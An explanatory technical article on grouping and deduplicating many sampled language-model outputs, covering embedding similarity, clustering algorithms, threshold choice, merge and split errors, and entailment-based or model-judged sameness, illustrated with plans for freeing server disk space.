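# Grouping and deduplicating many language-model outputs by embedding distance or judged sameness

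## Why many model outputs are grouped before a person sees them

A language model can return a different answer each time it receives the same request. People who use models for planning, programming or research often have software submit one request dozens or thousands of times, then choose among the resulting texts, called outputs. All the outputs for one request make up a pool. Most pools contain many near-duplicates, so a program usually groups the outputs it treats as the same and shows the reader one from each group. The program's test of sameness therefore determines which options the reader can consider. In one project on research ideas, grouping reduced 4,000 outputs to about 200.

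### Sampling a pool and choosing from it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the sampling temperature. When T is near zero, the highest-scoring token is drawn almost every time, so repeated requests return almost the same text. At a higher T, less likely tokens come up more often and the outputs begin to differ, but quality tends to fall. *G2* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers. Raising the temperature to 1.3 increased the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.02 to 4.63 and lowered the quality score from 7.97 to 7.69.

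The best way to use a pool of outputs depends on the task. For a question with one short correct answer, majority voting keeps the most common answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting requires deciding which answers are the same, since a program that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers will miscount the votes. Best-of-n scores n outputs with a second model or an automatic test and keeps the best one. Diverse best-of-n keeps several outputs that score well and differ from one another, which is useful when a person makes the final choice and may care about things the score leaves out.

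Eric Drexler's open agency model is a safety proposal based on this division of labour. Generative models produce diverse plans on request, and people choose among them with help from separate critics and evaluators, so most outputs go unused. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in increments.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) is a working system with a similar structure. One component proposes scientific hypotheses, a "proximity agent" clusters them, a ranking component compares them in pairs, and a scientist reviews the final proposal.

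### From 20 plans to a short list

Suppose that a server is running out of disk space and an administrator samples a model for 20 plans. The plans are mainly of four kinds:

- (A) copy the old logs to backup, then delete them;
- (B) delete the old logs;
- (C) move the old logs to other storage;
- (D) enlarge the disk.

Suppose a model writes twenty plans for freeing space on a server, of which nine are of kind A, six of kind B, three of kind C and two of kind D. Plans A and B read almost alike and free the same amount of space. The difference matters when someone needs a deleted log a month later, because the administrator can restore it only if plan A was used.

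Software gets from the 20 plans to a list that a person can read in five steps.

1. Sample a pool. The software sends the same request n times, here 20, at a temperature above zero.
2. Compare the outputs. It computes a similarity score or a same-or-different verdict for pairs of outputs. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs.
3. Form groups. It puts outputs that count as the same into one group.
4. Pick representatives. It chooses one output to stand for each group, such as the highest-scoring one or the most central one.
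5. Show a few. The reader sees the representatives, sometimes with the size of each group, and makes a choice.

The cheapest way to carry out the second step is with embeddings. An encoder model reads a text and returns a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, which is the text's embedding. The encoder's training gives texts with related content similar embeddings, so software can compare two texts as it would compare two points. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings u and v:

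cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The program treats two outputs as duplicates if their similarity is above a chosen threshold. Other pipelines ask a model whether two texts mean the same thing or, when the outputs are programs, run them and compare the results.

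### Merge errors and split errors

Grouping can produce two kinds of error. A split error puts two outputs that are the same in the relevant respect into different groups, as when the administrator sees both plans to enlarge the disk as separate options. A merge error puts two outputs that differ in the relevant respect into one group, as when A and B are grouped together.

The administrator notices the split error at once and loses only a few seconds to it, but can't see the merge error on the screen. If the program forms one group of 15 from plans A and B and picks a B plan to represent it, the list offers three options: delete the logs, move them, or enlarge the disk. The administrator can't tell from this list that nine of the 20 outputs included a backup. An A plan would be the safer representative, but a label reading "15 of 20 outputs" would then overstate how often the model proposed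 the backup. User complaints also lead to more merge errors, because users report the duplicates they can see, and when the designer lowers the threshold to remove them, the program merges more outputs that differ.

Answers to the same request tend to have similar embeddings even when they express different ideas, so merge errors are easy to make. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The median cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 20% when Claude Fable 5 labelled the ideas and 32% when a clustering algorithm separated them. A program that merged every pair above 0.8 would wrongly merge all of these.

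### How much current models repeat themselves

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known measurement of repetition, based on sampling 25 models 50 times each on 100 open-ended requests from real users, at temperature 1.0. The average similarity between outputs exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the resulting pools. The paper compared this with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the measurement and objected that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Part of the effect remained under a stricter comparison, in which pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the metaphors included a river.

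Other researchers have avoided embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

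*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose tasks are closer to planning than one-word answers are. Each problem has many correct solutions, and a program checks whether an output is correct and identifies which solution it uses. The tasks are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra, and a constrained planning task with ingredients called PantryPlan. The team sampled seven models eight times per problem: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

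Their measure uses q_c, the share of correct outputs that use solution c. The sum Σq_c² is the chance that two correct outputs use the same solution, and its inverse, 1/Σq_c², is the effective number of solutions. Five equally common solutions give an effective number of 5. Averaged over tasks and difficulty levels, the effective number for the seven models ranged from 1.17 (Claude Opus 5) to 1.47 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). At that rate, an administrator who sampled eight plans would mostly read repeats of the same plan.

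Drawing more samples had limited benefit. With 512 outputs per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average 1.72 colourings for the hardest graphs tested, and 1.34 solutions to Python problems that have about 355. Outputs for PantryPlan, the task most like the server example, were more varied, covering 4.9 to 6.9 of the 16 or 17 known solutions. These counts depend on what the checker treats as different. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that their training method added 0.42 distinct Python solutions per eight samples at the third difficulty level. The gain fell to zero when they counted a divisor and its partner (such as 3 and 4 as factors of 12) as one solution, although a gain of half a solution remained with another wording of the request.

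Much of the repetition comes from the training that follows once a model has learned to continue text, when developers train it on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with automatic rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through these stages, taking 16 outputs per request on 15 tasks. The average cosine distance between outputs (1 minus the similarity) fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning version and 0.11 in the version that answers directly. Variety of wording held steady or rose, so a filter that looks only for repeated phrases would miss most of the duplication. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On one set of Python problems, only 38% of the decline remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct outputs alone.

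Training with automatic rewards can reduce the variety of correct answers too. D'Aliberti and colleagues explain that every correct solution earns the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve the rarer ones. If one solution is slightly more common at first, it gets reinforced more often during training and becomes even more common.

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model by raising the temperature or changing the instructions, though a higher temperature can lower accuracy. On ModeBench, raising the temperature of GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 to 2, with its reasoning mode off, increased the number of distinct correct solutions in eight samples from 0.67 to 1.15 and lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%. For Kimi K3, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, largely because most outputs ran to the length limit. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless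 Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, generated pools of 150 stories, slogans and uses for everyday objects with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a response that would stand out from others to the same task raised the average cosine distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and also raised automatic quality scores.

Very large pools of outputs contain some rare ones. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) concludes from about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models that models can write novel poems but seldom do. A person who wants rare outputs has to draw many samples and will get many more copies of the common outputs along with each rare one.

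### Several models together

Mixing models slightly increases the number of distinct solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight outputs from one model with four from each of two models. All 21 pairings produced more distinct solutions than the average of their two models alone, by 0.12 to 0.27. The gain is small partly because different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the outputs of different models.

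Letting models talk to one another has not solved the problem. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and did this with Claude Sonnet 5, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-4-mini. Vocabulary kept growing, but the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 in cosine distance from the first ten. Reddit discussions matched to model conversations for topic and length ranged more widely. None of the 13 remedies the team tried, including mixing model families and prompting for diversity, reliably restored coherent variety. At temperature 2, Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words as at temperature 0, but its conversations moved less in meaning. Conversation without a set topic is a severe test, and independently sampled plans avoid the feedback that builds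 up when models read each other's text.

Agents with a definite goal have shown the same tendency. In *Athanor* (2026), four autonomous agents doing research on model training each chose the same dataset as their main source within the first hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of five agents that looked for ways to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. Some teams began with five different human ideas and others with one shared idea. The paper uses entropy to measure how widely each team's proposals were spread over eight families of methods, with 3 bits meaning that all eight were used equally. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one at 1.5. By the second half of the run, both were near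 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to using about 1.3 families equally.

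## Grouping by embedding distance

Comparing embeddings takes little compute because the encoder processes each output only once, and every later comparison is simple arithmetic. The encoder's training determines which texts are close together. The designer then chooses a threshold and a grouping algorithm, which determine how many groups the reader sees.

### What an encoder's distances express

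Developers train most sentence encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart. The unrelated texts are usually just other sentences from the same batch of training data. *miCSE* (2022) describes a common objective for this, called InfoNCE. In its simplest form, for a text x with partner x⁺ and unrelated texts x⁻, training minimises

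−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant called the temperature, which is unrelated to a language model's sampling temperature. The loss is small when x is much more similar to its partner than to the other texts.

A short distance between two embeddings means that the texts resemble the pairs the encoder was trained on, and those pairs differ between encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six encoders, one trained on paraphrases and two on large mixed collections of sentence pairs. SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, was trained on citations, so its distances partly reflect which papers cite each other. None of this training uses the results of carrying out a plan, so two plans for deleting old server logs could be close together even if only one includes a backup.

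Most pipelines rescale each embedding to length 1. The cosine similarity of two such unit vectors is u · v, and it fixes the ordinary (Euclidean) distance d between them:

d² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

A similarity of 0.8 gives d² = 0.4, or a distance of about 0.63. Higher similarity always means shorter distance, so ranking pairs by either measure gives the same order. Many papers use cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), which is half of d².

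### Greedy seeding, worked by hand

This table has one plan of each kind from the server example and a fifth plan, E, which attaches a second disk. The similarities are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: back up the logs, then delete them | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| B: delete the logs | 0.88 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| C: move the logs to other storage | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
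| D: enlarge the disk | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.82 |
| E: attach a second disk | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1 |

The simplest grouping algorithm is greedy seeding. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, uses it to group 50 sampled answers per question, with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and a threshold of 0.7. It has three steps:

1. Take the first output that has no group yet and make it the seed of a new group.
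2. Compare the seed with every other ungrouped output, and add those whose similarity reaches the threshold.
3. Repeat until every output has a group.

With a threshold of 0.8 and the plans in alphabetical order, A becomes the first seed. B (0.88) and C (0.84) join it. D becomes the next seed and E (0.82) joins it, making two groups. The next table shows the groups at other thresholds and with B or C moved to the front of the order.

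| Threshold | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | five separate plans | five separate plans | five separate plans |
| 0.85 | {A, B}, C, D, E | {A, B}, C, D, E | {A, B}, C, D, E |
| 0.80 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | {A, B}, C, {D, E} | {A, C}, B, {D, E} |
| 0.70 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | {A, B, C, E}, D |

At 0.80, the backup plan can share a group with the plan to delete the logs, the plan to move them, or both, depending only on which plan the model wrote first. Azizi acknowledges that the method depends on order and describes it as an efficient approximation.

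The order matters because "similar enough" is not transitive. B matches A and A matches C, but B and C do not match, with a similarity of only 0.74. An algorithm must either group B and C anyway or separate A from a plan it matches. If two texts each have similarity t to a third, the angle between them can be twice their angle to the third, so their similarity can be as low as 2t² − 1. This is 0.28 at t = 0.8 and about 0.81 even at t = 0.95.

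### Hierarchical merging, k-means and density

Hierarchical merging removes most of the dependence on order. Each output begins as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than a chosen cutoff. The designer has to choose a linkage, the rule that defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members from the two groups, complete linkage the most distant pair, and average linkage the mean distance over all such pairs.

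All three linkage methods first merge plans A and B, at a similarity of 0.88. The similarity between {A, B} and C is then 0.84 under single linkage, 0.79 under average linkage and 0.74 under complete linkage. With a cut at 0.8, single linkage adds C to the group and the other two leave it separate. All three also merge D with E, at 0.82. Single linkage gives the same groups as linking every pair above the threshold and treating each connected set as a group. This makes it prone to chaining. With a cut at 0.70, the link between C and E (0.71) joins all five plans into one group, although deleting the logs and attaching a disk have a similarity of 0.54.

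Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, chose average linkage because single linkage can connect unrelated groups and complete linkage is too sensitive to outliers. They grouped answers to detect false ones, on the theory that a model is less reliable when its answers to a question scatter over many groups. They merged groups only when the average similarity was at least 0.95, which worked best among five thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95. This high threshold suits their method because they attach the question to every answer before embedding it, and the shared words probably raise all the similarities. The same threshold would leave the five server plans separate.

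K-means requires the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each output to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its outputs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the sum of squared distances between outputs and their centres. The result can depend on where the centres start, so programs usually run the algorithm several times from different starting centres and keep the result with the lowest sum.

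For unit vectors, a group of two adds 1 − cos(u, v) to that sum. With k = 3, the best division of the plans is {A, B}, C and {D, E}, with a sum of 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. With k = 4, the algorithm separates D from E but still groups the backup plan with the deletion plan. K-means is convenient when a reader has time for exactly k options, but it returns k groups regardless of how many distinct ideas the pool contains.

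Density-based grouping finds crowded regions. Its standard algorithm, DBSCAN, takes a radius and a minimum count. An output is a core point if at least the minimum number of outputs, including itself, lie within the radius. DBSCAN groups core points that are within the radius of one another, adds their other neighbours, and labels everything else as noise. With a radius equivalent to a similarity of 0.8 and a minimum of three, only A is a core point, so A, B and C form a group and D and E become noise. A pipeline that discards noise would then leave out the option of a larger disk when it presents results to the administrator. With a minimum of two, DBSCAN gives the same groups as single linkage.

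A later version, HDBSCAN, handles regions of different density and replaces the fixed radius with a minimum group size. Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 models, with a minimum size of 15. It found 5 groups and left 10.7% of the metaphors ungrouped. On the same metaphors, a method based on a graph of nearest neighbours suggested 4 groups, and a probabilistic mixture model suggested 42 or 44, depending on how many numbers from each embedding it used. The number of groups therefore depends partly on the algorithm and its settings.

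| Method | Settings | Cost of grouping n outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy seeding | threshold, order of outputs | at most n comparisons per group |
| Hierarchical merging | linkage, cut | all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, then about n² log n steps to merge |
| K-means | k, starting centres | n × k comparisons per round |
| DBSCAN | radius, minimum count | up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, fewer with a search index |

The amount of computation seldom matters for pools that a person might read. A pool of 4,000 outputs has about 8 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare in seconds.

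### Why a threshold does not carry over to another encoder

Tacheny tested six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings of 0.81 to 0.86. But their scores were on very different scales, so a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) reports that two encoders mostly agreed on the ranking of 18,785 pairs of idioms but kept very different numbers of pairs at the same threshold.

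The temperature τ in the training objective explains part of the difference. Suppose a text's similarity to its partner is 0.05 higher than its similarity to an unrelated text. With τ = 0.05, the partner's term in the objective is e¹, or about 2.7, times as large as the unrelated text's term. With τ = 0.01, it is e⁵, or about 148, times as large. At the lower temperature, small gaps are therefore enough to satisfy the objective, and training does little to push unrelated texts far apart.

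The E5 encoders use a temperature of τ = 0.01, while the default in the sentence-transformers library is 0.05, according to the discussion thread *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*. According to the *E5-large* model card on Hugging Face, the model's scores mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.0, and users should rely on their order. In another thread, *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reports a similarity of 0.79 between "armadillo" and "read".

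SPECTER2 similarities fall in an even narrower range. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used SPECTER2 to match generated research ideas with later papers, and found that similarities between texts on AI lay between 0.91 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore merge all of these texts. At a threshold of 0.93 or below, nearly every idea matched some paper. At 0.96, the threshold Jiang adopted, 81% of the ideas from a system that searched the literature had a match, compared with 42% from a system that did not.

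One remedy is to convert each encoder's scores to the scale of human ratings. Tacheny fitted an increasing curve for each encoder on 5,749 rated pairs and then applied a threshold of 0.8 to the converted scores. Across encoders and curve types, people had also rated between 79% and 86% of the accepted pairs at 0.8 or more. With raw scores, the figure ranged from 29% to 73%.

The translated scores were too low on two other datasets, whose annotators had rated how related the sentences were. Nearly all the texts used for the curves were single sentences, so a designer who groups long plans would need ratings of plans. An increasing curve also leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged. In the invented table, A and B (0.88) are more similar than D and E (0.82), so no threshold, calibrated or not, can merge D and E, the two disk plans, while keeping the backup plan separate from plain deletion.

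Other researchers set the threshold from the pool itself. Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *StructSim*, split ideas into components and set the threshold for merging them at the 5th percentile of pairwise distances. This adapts to the encoder and the topic, but it treats the closest 5% of pairs as near-duplicates even in a pool that has none. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes a search for reused code that combines similarity with four independent checks of each pair. For each encoder, the search tries 200 thresholds and keeps the highest that loses no pair approved by the checks. This needs no human labels, but plans written in ordinary language rarely come with such checks.

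### From 4,000 research ideas to about 200

The best-known use of an embedding threshold on model outputs is in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and told the model to avoid repeating them. They embedded the ideas with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. This left about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. They concluded that repetition limits how much generating more ideas can help in finding better ones.

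They chose the 0.8 threshold "based on manual inspection", and a small change to it would alter how some of their published pairs are grouped. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both break a question into nested parts and combine the model's confidence in each. Their similarity is 0.81, so the later one counts as a duplicate. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask the model to hold several answers at once and derive its uncertainty from them, but their similarity is 0.77, so they count as two ideas. A threshold of 0.75 would merge both pairs, and 0.85 would merge neither. In Tacheny's test, 36% of the sentence pairs that this encoder scored at 0.8 or above had human ratings below 0.8. That rate may not hold for research proposals, but it gives some reason to expect merge errors.

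In a large pool, even rare errors have a large effect. Suppose that any two ideas exceed the threshold with probability p, independently of all other pairs. The i-th idea then survives with probability (1 − p)^(i−1), and the expected number of survivors among n ideas is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

If pairs match independently, a match rate of one pair in 200 is enough to reduce 4,000 ideas to 200. If all 4,000 were different and the program wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, about 980 would survive. Real ideas form clusters, so the independence assumption is crude, but the calculation shows that the number of surviving ideas can level off because of both real repetition and accumulated merge errors.

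The result also depends on which earlier ideas each new idea is compared with. Si and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones, including those already counted as duplicates. If the server plans come in the order B, A, C, D, E, this rule removes A because it matches B, then C because it matches A. This leaves "delete the logs" and "enlarge the disk" but loses the plan to move the logs, which matches neither. Under the independence assumption, comparing each new idea only with the survivors would leave about 600 of the 4,000 ideas instead of 200.

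Earlier in 2024, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch used the same threshold in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* and estimated a much larger number of unique ideas. They asked GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for under $50, compared the ideas with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and estimated the total supply from how quickly repeats appeared in runs of about 1,200 ideas. They estimated about 3,700 unique ideas with a plain request and 4,700 when the model first drafted a list and then revised it to be bolder. The two results do not conflict, because the encoder, task and text length all differ from those of Si and colleagues. Meincke and colleagues warned that another encoder could change the numbers dramatically.

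Later work supports the finding that returns diminish, but not that 200 unique ideas is a general limit. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) used Si and colleagues' pipeline to generate 500 ideas on each of 12 other topics, which left 138 unique ideas per topic after deduplication. Si and colleagues had generated eight times as many ideas per topic but got only about 45% more unique ones.

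*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a test with a newer model, GPT-5 mini, on product concepts, exam questions and writing prompts. With repeated independent requests, the number of HDBSCAN groups stopped growing after about 300 ideas. By then, the average distance from a new idea to its nearest earlier one had fallen to about 0.20, a similarity of 0.80. That distance alone is weak evidence of repetition, because Schaeffer and colleagues, using the same encoder, found many pairs of different ideas that were at least as similar. When the software kept a record of earlier ideas and filtered out close matches, the number of groups kept growing past 500 ideas.

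The threshold of 0.8 has become a convention. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) takes it from Si and colleagues and finds 22 groups among 24 research directions written for different researchers. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also links ideas at 0.80, but uses the result only to check a count based on categories, because that result depends on the encoder and the threshold.

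*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) avoids a threshold by using the Vendi score. This score is an effective number of different outputs, computed by dividing the similarity matrix by the number of outputs, finding the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, and taking exp(−Σ λ log λ). For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a pair at 0.8 counts as 1.38 outputs and a pair at 0 counts as 2. By this measure, ten hypotheses from ten randomly chosen models were slightly more varied than ten from one model for every scientific paper tested. The score still depends on the encoder's scale. If an encoder gives two unrelated texts a similarity of 0.8, they also count as 1.38 outputs.

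## Grouping by mutual entailment and by a model's judgement of sameness

In the server example, no similarity threshold could merge the two disk plans and still keep the backup plan separate from plain deletion. Mutual entailment, a relation from logic, is a stricter test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and the entailment is mutual when each text entails the other. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" meet this test. "The administrator moved the old logs to a storage server" entails "The administrator moved the old logs", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, since the logs could have gone to a tape drive.

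Mutual entailment is transitive, unlike similarity above a threshold. If X and Y entail each other, and Y and Z entail each other, then so do X and Z. A pool of outputs therefore divides into the same groups whatever order a program processes them in. In practice, programs have to estimate entailment with a trained model, whose predictions can conflict.

### The grouping algorithm

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the usual algorithm for sampled answers. They used an entailment classifier, a fairly small language model trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled. It reads two texts in order and returns "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", where neutral means that the first text neither implies the second nor rules it out. The algorithm has five steps:

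1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing group.
3. For each comparison, put the question in front of both answers and run the classifier twice, once in each direction.
4. If both runs return "entailment", add the answer to that group.
5. If no group matches, start a new one. Repeat from step 2 until every answer has a group.

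The question is included because short answers are often not statements. "Paris" by itself is neither true nor false, so it can't entail anything. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

Comparing each answer with only the first member of each group reduces the number of comparisons. Twenty answers that fall into four groups need at most 70, against 190 for all pairs. This shortcut relies on transitivity, meaning that an answer that matches a group's first member would match the others too.

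### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers to estimate how likely a model was to be right, as Abdaljalil and colleagues later did with embeddings. A model whose answers scatter over many groups is less likely to be right. Kuhn and colleagues measured this scatter with semantic entropy, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the total probability of the answers in group c.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If these are treated as three different answers, their entropy is 0.94, which suggests considerable uncertainty. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the uncertainty was about wording.

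Kuhn and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model generate ten answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The answers formed 1.89 groups on average when the model had answered correctly and 3.89 when it had not. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83, and the number of groups alone gave 0.79.

Grouping errors matter more when the groups are used to build a reading list than when they are used to estimate uncertainty. A few misplaced answers may barely change an uncertainty score averaged over thousands of questions, but a reader choosing among a few representatives loses an option each time different answers are wrongly grouped together.

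### How accurate the classifier is

Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets. It matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The average, about 94%, is for an entailment classifier on short factual answers. It doesn't measure how well a language model would judge sameness, and it gives little idea of how well either would do on plans.

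Accuracy also depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the classifier was right on only 61 of the 100 verdicts that the team checked. People raise the temperature to get more varied outputs, which makes grouping more useful but can also make it less reliable. Newer models may stay coherent at temperatures where the early model in that test did not.

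### Replacing the classifier with an equivalence judge

A general language model can replace the classifier, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal did this in 2024 with GPT-3.5, using a prompt that McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The prompt contains the question and two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 has to judge whether the first answer semantically entails the second, choosing from the same three replies as the classifier.

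Other researchers have a model judge sameness directly. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, ask the judge whether two candidates give the same answer to the question, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sample 16 answers per question and have a judge group them. They use each group's share of the answers as the model's confidence in that answer. In their main experiments, one Qwen model both wrote and judged the answers, so any failure to distinguish two answers could affect both the writing and the grouping.

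Entailment, a judge's label or score, and embedding similarity are still the main options in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a November 2026 survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues. Its example of the problem is the pair of answers "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing but have almost no characters in common.

Asking whether two outputs give "the same answer to the question" is a looser test than mutual entailment. "Charles Darwin" and "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" give the same answer to a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but the first doesn't entail the second, because it omits the date. The looser test avoids a split error here, but the judge must decide which details matter.

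### When the verdicts conflict

A judge may match X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z. Greedy assignment, the method in the five steps above, does not detect most such conflicts because it skips most pairs. The groups can then depend on which answer came first. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this and reported that it caused no noticeable trouble, since the verdicts on their answers were usually clear-cut.

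Grouping by connected components removes the dependence on order. It works like single linkage, with the judge's judgements of sameness as links, and is just as prone to chaining, since one false link joins two whole groups. Suppose two true groups have ten outputs each and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly linking each of the 100 pairs between them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

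Manchingal and colleagues use both methods, with five fine-tuned versions of a model as judges. They work through the answers from most to least probable and add an answer to a group only if all five versions judge it the same as the group's representative. They then make a coarser grouping from connected components, linking two answers if at least one version judges them the same. Where the two groupings differ, the five versions gave conflicting verdicts.

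Spectral clustering uses all the verdicts together. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, treats each verdict as a noisy link between two texts. A link appears with probability p if the texts mean the same and with a different probability q if they don't. The method records the links in a matrix E, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, and subtracts E from a diagonal matrix D that holds each text's number of links. K eigenvectors of D − E give each text K coordinates, and k-means then groups the texts by those coordinates.

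Scattered errors matter much less here. With two groups of ten, p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, a text has on average 8.6 links inside its own group and 0.5 outside it, so one false link has little influence. Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the entropy computed from these groups approaches the entropy of the true groups as the number of texts grows. The method requires the number of groups, K, in advance, though cross-validation can estimate it. It also requires a judge to compare every pair, which takes about 8 million calls for a pool of 4,000 texts.

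The proof assumes that errors behave like random noise, but a judge's errors may be systematic. If it judges "back up the logs, then delete them" to be the same as "delete the logs", it will probably link nearly all 54 pairs between the nine A plans and the six B plans. Spectral clustering would then find one group of 15, and more verdicts from the same judge would only reinforce that result.

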